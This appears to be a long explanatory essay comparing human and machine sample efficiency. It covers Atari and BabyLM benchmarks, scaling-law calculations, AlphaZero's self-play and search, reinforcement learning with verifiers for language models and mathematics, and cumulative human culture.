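Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

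### Atari games in two hours

Algorithms that start with very little prior knowledge have also come to need much less play. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, a reinforcement learning system that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It trained on each game for about 38 days of playing time, roughly 450 times as long as the two hours or so that a professional games tester had practised. DQN reached at least three-quarters of the tester's score on 29 of the games.

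Researchers later turned the two hours into a benchmark, Atari 100k, which allows a system 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. In 2021, EfficientZero achieved a median score slightly above the human reference. It learned to predict what would happen next in a game, used the predictions to plan its moves, and trained repeatedly on stored experience. In 2023, another system, Bigger, Better, Faster, reached about the human level without planning, by using a larger network and reusing each piece of experience more often. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 averaged more than twice the human score.

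A few games on which machines score extremely well pull that average up, and with a median just above the human reference, machines still score below it on nearly half the games. Two hours' practice is also a low standard for a human player, and developers can tune their methods on the games in the benchmark. Even so, the amount of play needed has fallen several hundredfold since 2015. Most of the play DQN needed was due to its training method, so the gap between DQN and people was not a fixed property of machine learning.

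### Sensory experience

The word count leaves out everything that people see, touch and do. Patel estimates that including sensory data would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The ratios then become much smaller:

| Person's experience by adulthood | Model with 10 trillion tokens | Model with 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens (language only) | 50,000 times | 500,000 times |
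| 10 billion tokens (with the senses) | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 100 billion tokens (with the senses) | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The sensory figures are rough, because there is no standard way to convert a second of sight into tokens. Patel's main reply is that the billions of extra sensory tokens can't be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

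This shows that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but not that people could do without sensory experience altogether. A blind child still hears, handles objects and moves around, and a deaf child sees. The claim about the amount of language is weaker. A deaf child with signing parents can watch conversation all day, while deaf children who have no early access to a sign language often have lasting difficulty with grammar. Experience of language seems harder to replace than sight or hearing.

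Experiments with models haven't settled how much the senses help. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* describes a model that learned from dozens of hours of video from a camera on one child's head. It matched words such as "ball" and "cat" to the right pictures more often than not. *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, covers a larger test, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, which researchers from Meta, Stanford and elsewhere based on about 1,000 hours of such video. Leading models did worse than expected on this untidy footage.

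Captioned pictures haven't helped in the BabyLM competition either. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence that sensory experience doesn't matter, because few teams tried and a captioned photograph of a ball is a poor substitute for playing with one.

### Model size

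Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain's 100 trillion synapses are 20 times the 5 trillion weights that Patel guesses for a leading model. To see how much data greater size could save, we can use a neural scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data.

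Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same computation. Suppose that a developer raises N by 1% and cuts D by 1%. The size term falls by about a% of its value, and the data term rises by about b% of its value. At the optimum these changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the number of weights grow without limit. The size term disappears, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

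B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Solving for the saving in data gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving depends only on the exponents a and b, not on E, A or B. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5 times. A 2024 re-analysis of their data by Besiroglu and colleagues put a at about 0.35 and b at about 0.37, which gives about 7 times. Patel gives a factor of about 10. With a saving of 8.5 times, a model that now needs 10 trillion tokens would still need 1.2 trillion, or about 6,000 times a person's 200 million.

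The result depends on starting from a compute-optimal model, which has about 20 training tokens for each weight. Patel's guess of 5 trillion weights fits that ratio if the model trains on 100 trillion tokens. But developers often prefer smaller models, which are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. A model with that ratio is a hundredth of the optimal size for its data, so its size term is 100^0.34, or 4.8, times that of the optimal model. A model of unlimited size could then match it with about 1/300 of the data. If the smaller model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the unlimited one would still need about 33 billion, or roughly 170 times the person's total.

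Both calculations also assume that the fitted law holds for models of unlimited size, far beyond any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. There is evidence that it fails when data is scarce. Because the law adds separate terms for size and data, it implies that having less data raises the loss by the same amount for large and small models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the text, and found that the increase was greater for larger models. A model with little data therefore gains less from extra weights than the law predicts. If the same is true at larger scales, 8.5 is too generous.

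Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models. The calculation partly supports him, because making models larger can't close the gap on its own. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their exponents to one training method, and a better method could have a different curve.

### Language models with a child's share of words

*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) reported that infants learn language far more efficiently than chatbots. The article drew on interviews with researchers in an MIT Technology Review feature rather than on a new experiment. One of those researchers, the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words would be "a nonsense generator".

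The BabyLM competition has tested this kind of claim since 2023. Teams train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%.

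The best scores that Bazin and colleagues report are 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, both from a design called GPT-BERT. The tenfold increase in text cut the error rate from 19% to 14%. If each further tenfold increase cut it by the same proportion, the model would match people at about 1.3 billion words. That is about 25 times the roughly 50 million words that children have heard by the age of five, when their grammar is nearly adult. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but on this test the ratio of the model's words to a child's looks closer to tens than to tens of thousands.

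The gap is wider for rarer constructions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front and leave the first in place. The rule depends on sentence structure, not word order, and children hear few examples that would reveal this. GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on tests of question formation, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. From the competition's first round, Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that plausibly resembles human learning. Bazin and colleagues are more doubtful, largely because they give more weight to constructions like this one.

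Knowledge of the world takes more text to learn than grammar does. Among models trained on 100 million words, the highest score at the time on the BabyLM competition's test of world knowledge was 59.5%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). Guessing would give 50%. These models also don't reliably learn a new task from examples in their context, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism for doing so appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Grammar, facts and the ability to learn from examples each take a different amount of data, so a single ratio between human and machine data hides these differences.

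The kind of text explains little of the gap. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues describe, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. Teams have also tried giving models simple sentences before complex ones, in the order a child hears them, but this hasn't consistently helped.

The competition gives models a large advantage by letting them go over the text repeatedly. The first two rounds set no limit. Since 2025 the organisers have allowed about ten passes, so a model given 100 million words can process about a billion in total. They argue that people also revisit what they remember, but that hundreds of repetitions would be implausible.

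Scores haven't risen steadily. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in early May, the best English BLiMP score in the 2026 round for models trained on 100 million words was 80.75%. The best score in 2024 was 86%, and the limit on repetition may partly explain the drop. There has been more progress in making models smaller. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a 12-million-weight model that scored 71% after training on 10 million words, while the organisers' GPT-2 model, ten times as large, scored 65%.

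### Whether training is becoming more efficient

Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years. He thinks models have got better mainly because companies have fed them more and better data. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. From this short gap he infers that data matters more than training methods, because a competitor can collect training data by querying a rival's model but can't easily copy how the rival trained it. The inference is indirect, since methods also spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

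Companies had little reason to use text sparingly while it was plentiful. That is changing because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to figures cited by Kim and colleagues. The simplest response is to reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition fades quickly, as summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

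Kim and colleagues studied how a model could learn more from 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person. With standard methods, too many passes over the data or too many weights eventually made the model worse, because it memorised the text. The researchers prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling weights towards zero during training. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these techniques. That figure is an extrapolation to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, but much of the benefit is available in practice. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

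The gain was larger when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement. Patel argues that even pretrained models learn new skills wastefully, and in this case much of the waste came from the training method.

Xu and colleagues found a further improvement by training the model to predict the next token when some of the earlier ones were hidden. They estimate that adding this to strong weight decay is worth about 1.3 times as much data. Closing a 50,000-fold gap would still take six or seven independent gains as large as Kim and colleagues' fivefold one.

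These methods need less data because they use more computation on each token, as the Atari systems did for each hour of play. People may do something similar, since Choshen and colleagues think BabyLM models are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does.

Forecasting when AI systems will acquire a skill depends on whether developers can afford the inefficiency. As Patel points out, nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. A company can train a model this way because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. A skill that takes a lot of experience may therefore come early if the experience is cheap to collect or generate, and late if it has to come from slow or costly activity in the physical world.

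## Learning by self-play and search

A program gets experience most easily when it can generate its own, as it can in a board game by playing both sides. DeepMind trained two well-known systems this way in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game. Both started from random weights and used no human games. Their predecessor, AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had first learned to imitate expert players.

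### How the AlphaZero loop works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and a value v. This value estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The search then builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero, give the rule for choosing which move to follow. It is the move a with the highest value of

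Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gave that move. N(a) is the number of simulations through the move, N is the number through all moves from the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.

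Earlier Go programs used a similar rule without the network's probabilities. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, gives the rule's second term as a constant times √(ln N / N(a)). This is infinite for a move with no simulations, so the search has to try every legal move. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so the 800 simulations AlphaZero used for each move in training would average about three per legal move under the older rule. AlphaZero can largely ignore moves to which its network gives a low probability and look further ahead on the rest.

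After the simulations, AlphaZero plays a move, choosing each with a probability proportional to the number of simulations through it. It continues for both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define as

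l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here p(a) is the network's probability for a move and π(a) is the share of simulations that went through it. The first term is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is small when p(a) matches π(a). The third penalises large weights, which reduces the risk of memorising particular games. The updated network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

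### A position with three moves

Suppose that a player has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values the position at 0.1. With c = 1, the search might look like this after 16 simulations:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Average value | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.24 | 0.54 |
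| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | −0.20 |

The next simulation goes through B. If it reaches a position worth 0.5 to the player, B's average rises to (4 × 0.30 + 0.5)/5 = 0.34. If the averages then settle at 0.10 for A, 0.35 for B and −0.40 for C, the rule will send about 64 of 800 simulations through A, 733 through B and three through C. AlphaZero will then very probably play B, although the network gave A the highest probability.

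Suppose the player goes on to win, so z = 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the second is about 1.15. If training changed the network's probabilities to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05 and its value to 0.2, these terms would fall to 0.64 and 0.50. A single training step changes the network much less than this, but the changes add up over millions of positions. When a similar position comes up later, the network already gives B the highest probability, so the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

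The method works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues measured the difference in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The final AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and 5,185 with search. Each round of training gives the network some of the benefit of the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

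### Years of games in a few hours

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

By comparison, a human professional who played ten games every day for 20 years would play 73,000 games. That is a generous estimate, since a serious game can last several hours.

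| Learner | Games | Time taken | Time if played one after another | Games relative to the professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 73,000 | 20 years | 20 years | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 9 years | 67 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4.5 years | 600 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 20 years | 290 |

The fourth column is the number of games multiplied by DeepMind's thinking time per move and by the typical game lengths from Berner and colleagues, about 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. AlphaZero spent only 40 milliseconds on each chess move in training, but 44 million games would still have taken more than four years on one machine. DeepMind finished in nine hours by using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

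AlphaZero learned chess almost 20,000 times faster than the professional, but it needed 600 times as many games. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference in sample efficiency, because AlphaZero ended up far stronger than any person. If AlphaGo Zero played at a steady rate, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after about 2.5 million games, which is still 34 professional careers' worth. Counting games also leaves out most of the machine's experience, because AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, or nearly three trillion over its chess training.

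The systems did have some prior knowledge. DeepMind gave them the rules and designed networks that matched the grid of the board. For AlphaGo Zero, it also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the meaning of a position. AlphaZero did not use this, because chess lacks the same symmetry.

Learning from human games would have helped AlphaGo Zero only at first. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players. It started out stronger than AlphaGo Zero and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitation alone does little to help a system find moves that its teachers don't play.

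### What made these games easy to learn

People find Go and chess hard largely because they can't examine many continuations without losing track and can play only a few games a day. Neither limit applies to a computer. The years a professional spends on the game mostly reflect these limits, so they are a poor guide to how long a machine will need.

Other properties of the games matter more for a machine. The rules are an exact simulator, so AlphaZero can work out the position after any sequence of moves without playing them on a real board. The rules also determine the result of each game, so no expert has to judge it. An extra game requires only computation, and nothing breaks when the system loses.

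Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays a world champion loses every time, so they learn almost nothing from the result about which moves were better. The result of a game without draws carries one bit of information if each side is equally likely to win, but only 0.08 bits if one side wins 99% of the time. When both players use the same network, the games stay close as the system improves.

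When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, they suggested that similar techniques might work for problems such as protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of many proteins accurately, but it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already measured. Folding had no fast, exact simulator to serve the purpose that the rules of Go served for AlphaGo Zero.

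### StarCraft and Dota

Video games test these explanations because they have clear winners and run on a computer, but lack some of the other advantages of board games. In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing.

According to DeepMind (2019), its StarCraft system, AlphaStar, first learned basic strategies by imitating human games. This was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time, which is roughly the standard of a gold-league player and well below the top. Random commands in StarCraft rarely produce a useful army, so a system that started from random play, without human examples, would see few games worth learning from.

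AlphaStar then trained against a league of other agents with different strategies. Playing only the latest version of itself could have made it cycle through the same strategies, because StarCraft strategies can beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, and a system that learns to beat one may forget how to beat another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the final system was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

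OpenAI Five had no human games to imitate, but it needed 45,000 years of play and help from its engineers. One reason is that a game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions, by Berner and colleagues' count, so the final result gives very little information about any one of them. They found that extra rewards for steps such as collecting resources were important to successful training. The system also had thousands of possible actions to choose from at each decision, and no tree search to improve on the network's choices.

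Self-play can also leave gaps in a system's skill, because the system practises mainly against opponents that play as it does. When OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five, 29 of 3,193 teams beat it, some more than once. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that is far stronger than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge a group of stones that formed a ring. The program would lose to an ordinary amateur, but amateurs who learned its trick could use it against KataGo themselves.

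### The order in which AlphaZero learned chess

If the skill itself determined the order in which people learn its parts, a machine that taught itself should follow much the same order. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network at different points in training. They recorded the network's internal activity for positions from human games, then tested whether a simple formula could recover a concept from that activity, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen. They also examined which concepts best predicted the network's own evaluation of a position.

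Material, the total value of each side's pieces, was the first concept to predict the network's evaluations, starting after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about 32,000 steps. Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first, usually in their first lesson. At the speed of the original AlphaZero run, 16,000 steps correspond to about a million games.

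Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared samples of games from different versions of AlphaZero before he saw the measurements. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better. He attributed the next improvement, up to 64,000 steps, mostly to king safety. His judgement supports the order that the measurements suggest. However, a concept that researchers can recover from a network isn't necessarily one that the network uses to choose moves.

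Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, the short sequences that win material or give checkmate, before long-term strategy. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the versions play each other from ten tactical openings and ten quieter ones. The version at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 by an estimated 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quieter ones. The 22-point difference fits Kramnik's view, but it is small and could have other explanations.

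AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while those of human players became more varied over time. White has 20 legal first moves, and the untrained network treated them about equally, which corresponds to log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits of variety. After a million steps, three training runs had narrowed this to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight moves. In 135 recorded human games from before 1800, White nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares, and the variety was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among three or four moves.

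This comparison is with the history of chess, in which players copied one another's openings, so it doesn't show how one person learns. Chance also affected which openings AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four training runs came to prefer the Berlin defence for Black, and the other two preferred an older reply. People had long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik used it successfully at the top level. AlphaZero's games also contain features that human games lack, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

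Ladders in Go are a clear exception to the pattern of AI systems learning skills in the same order as people. A ladder is a capture in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally, sometimes across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A likely reason is that a person can follow the zigzag by repeating one simple idea, whereas a search has to look dozens of moves ahead.

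### The same loop in language models

A language model can train on mathematics or programming in a similar way. It writes many answers to each problem, a verifier marks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a widely used version, in which each answer's score is its reward minus the average reward for all the sampled answers to that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

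If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the text in the right answers and lowers the probability of the text in the wrong ones. As in a board game, training works best when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

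DeepSeek applied this method to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's average accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

A language model has no opponent that improves along with it, so a fixed set of problems becomes too easy. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own problems about short computer programs. The model might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code showed whether each answer was right. The model also earned a reward for writing problems of suitable difficulty. A problem it always or never solved earned nothing, and any other problem earned 1 minus the model's average success rate on it. For example, a problem it solved a quarter of the time earned 0.75.

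Zhao and colleagues took a pretrained coding model with 7 billion weights and raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from about 40% to 50%, using no problems written by people. The "zero" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training. The model had already been pretrained on a vast amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaZero began with random moves.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how such training improves with computation in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

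R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computation used, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the computation needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. With R₀ at 20%, A at 60%, B at 1 and M at 10,000 processor-hours, the success rate reaches 40% after 10,000 processor-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

Khatri and colleagues used the early part of one run to predict its later results, up to 100,000 processor-hours, fairly accurately. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model reach it sooner. The curve helps predict how a particular run will continue, but a new method or a better pretrained model can have a different ceiling.

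### Proof checkers and mathematics

A proof checker is the closest thing mathematics has to the rules of a game. In a system such as Lean, a mathematician or a program writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows. The checker determines which steps are legal, what remains to be proved after each one and when the proof is finished.

DeepMind used Lean for AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. As in AlphaZero, a network suggested steps, a search examined where they led, and the network learned from the resulting proofs. A language model supplied practice problems by translating millions of statements from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. For a particularly hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variations, some of which it could solve,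 and trained on those variations first.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof and a geometry system together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. It took up to three days on a problem, while the students had nine hours for all six. People also had to translate the problems into Lean by hand.

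Progress since then has been very fast. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 points with proofs in ordinary language. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks on that year's problems. In research mathematics, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns the limits of approximate solutions. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the release included a version for Lean, and an expert who had worked on the conjecture for years said that the proof used a completely new construction.

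This is one of the hardest skills for people to learn. Research mathematicians typically study for about a decade after leaving school, and few of them settle a famous conjecture. A forecaster who ranked skills by years of training would have put this one near the end of the list, after a lot of office work that AI still does unreliably.

Mathematics plausibly came early because proofs are easy to check, but the results can't show how much this contributed. The models had also learned from centuries of mathematical writing, and people sometimes guided the work. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that the mathematician Carlo Pagano had guided a team of Google DeepMind's agents to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, in number theory. The 2025 Olympiad results show that a model can do well without writing its proofs in a formal language. A proof checker also can't determine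 which theorems are worth proving, or whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new skills

Researchers disagree about whether training with a verifier gives a language model new skills or only makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of a model's attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models usually caught up and then solved more problems.

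To see how this can happen, suppose the original model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the original model averages 11% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the first. Training makes the model far more useful but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

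Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that some of the improvement comes from existing skill. In *Spurious Rewards*, they rewarded one model's answers at random, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had much of the ability. But the effect mostly disappeared in models outside that model's family.

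By contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks in *ProRL*. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest, which suggests that some earlier experiments had stopped too soon or used too narrow a set of problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. AlphaZero's untrained network gave every legal move some probability, so in principle it could have played a perfect game by luck, but nobody would say it already knew how to play chess. Similarly, a model may sometimes get each step of a proof right but be unable to produce the whole proof. If a proof needs 40 correct steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will find the proof once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, which in practice means never.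 If training raises the figure to 95% a step, the model succeeds about 13% of the time.

A model that can't yet write a 40-step proof won't learn to by attempting only that proof, because it would never earn a reward. It has to improve on shorter proofs first, as AlphaZero improved against weaker versions of itself. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems may therefore mostly strengthen existing skills, while training on problems that get steadily harder can take a model well beyond them. A forecaster learns more from whether developers can supply such problems, with a verifier for each, than from how many years people take to learn the skill.

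## Learning from other people's knowledge

AlphaZero had to discover everything it knew about chess beyond the rules. People rarely learn like this. A student can pick up the basics of calculus in a year because mathematicians spent generations working them out and teachers then found simpler ways to explain them. The time a person takes to learn a skill usually doesn't include the time it took to invent it.

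### Cumulative culture

Many animals learn from one another, but the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued in the 1990s that only people build on what they learn. Someone invents a crude tool or practice, and others copy it. Eventually one of them improves it, and others copy the improvement. Tomasello compared this to a ratchet, a device that turns in only one direction.

*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) lists four conditions for the process: an individual changes a behaviour, others learn the new version, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Even homing pigeons meet these conditions. In one experiment, a bird that knew a route flew it with a novice, and the researchers then kept replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. After five generations, the pairs flew a shorter route than birds that had repeated the journey without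 new partners. Human culture goes much further because people also combine inventions and put them to new uses, which gives them skills that nobody could have invented alone.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. As *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains, people make it edible by soaking and toasting it thoroughly, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step would notice nothing at first and would have little chance of learning from experience why the step matters, so it is safer to copy the whole recipe.

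Henrich also modelled how many people it takes to sustain a difficult skill. In each generation, N learners copy the most skilled person from the generation before. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake. If a typical copy falls short by α, and β measures how much copies vary, the skill of the best learner changes on average by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

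The skill improves when this is positive, which requires N to be greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A smaller group gradually loses the skill. The group needs about 600 learners if α is seven times β, and about 1,700 if α is eight times β.

A company can copy a trained AI model's weights exactly, so α is zero and the skill survives even if only one copy exists. But β is also zero, so copying alone never improves the skill.

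Inherited knowledge also changes the comparison between AlphaZero, with its 44 million games, and a chess professional, who learned from earlier players. The largest commercial databases hold roughly ten million of those players' games. If we counted all of them as the professional's experience, the ratio of AlphaZero's games to the professional's would fall from about 600 to about four. A fair ratio lies between these figures, because professionals learn from some of the recorded games but nobody studies more than a small fraction of them.

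People bring knowledge inherited from others even to tasks that are new to them. *Culture's building blocks* describes an experiment in which pairs of people built model cars from LEGO. None had to learn by trial and error that all four wheels should roll in the same direction.

### What language models inherit

A language model acquires most of its cultural knowledge during pretraining. The text it trains on contains the results of centuries of trial and error, though writers usually leave out the failed attempts. Companies then pay experts to write examples of good work, such as a lawyer's review of a contract, and train the model to imitate those examples.

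Experts also write grading criteria, called rubrics, for work that no verifier can check. A rubric for the contract review might give four points for finding a clause that lets a supplier cancel if the company is sold, two for quoting it accurately, three for explaining what it means for the buyer and one for clear writing. Another model scores each answer against the rubric. An answer that finds and explains the clause but misquotes it and is badly written gets seven points out of ten. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Experts can use a rubric to teach a model their judgement without writing an example of every good answer, but they can teach only the part they can put into words.

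A model can also learn from a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek compared this with trial and error (reinforcement learning), starting from the same pretrained model with 32 billion weights. The model solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 73% after training on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The second figure doesn't account for the work of training DeepSeek-R1, just as a student's progress in calculus doesn't account for the work behind the teacher's knowledge.

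### Whether each skill needs hundreds of experts

Dwarkesh Patel says that the hundreds of experts behind each skill have to write rubrics and explain their reasoning as well as produce examples. He points to job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings, and to a data industry that earns billions of dollars a year. He also says that a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times in training, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

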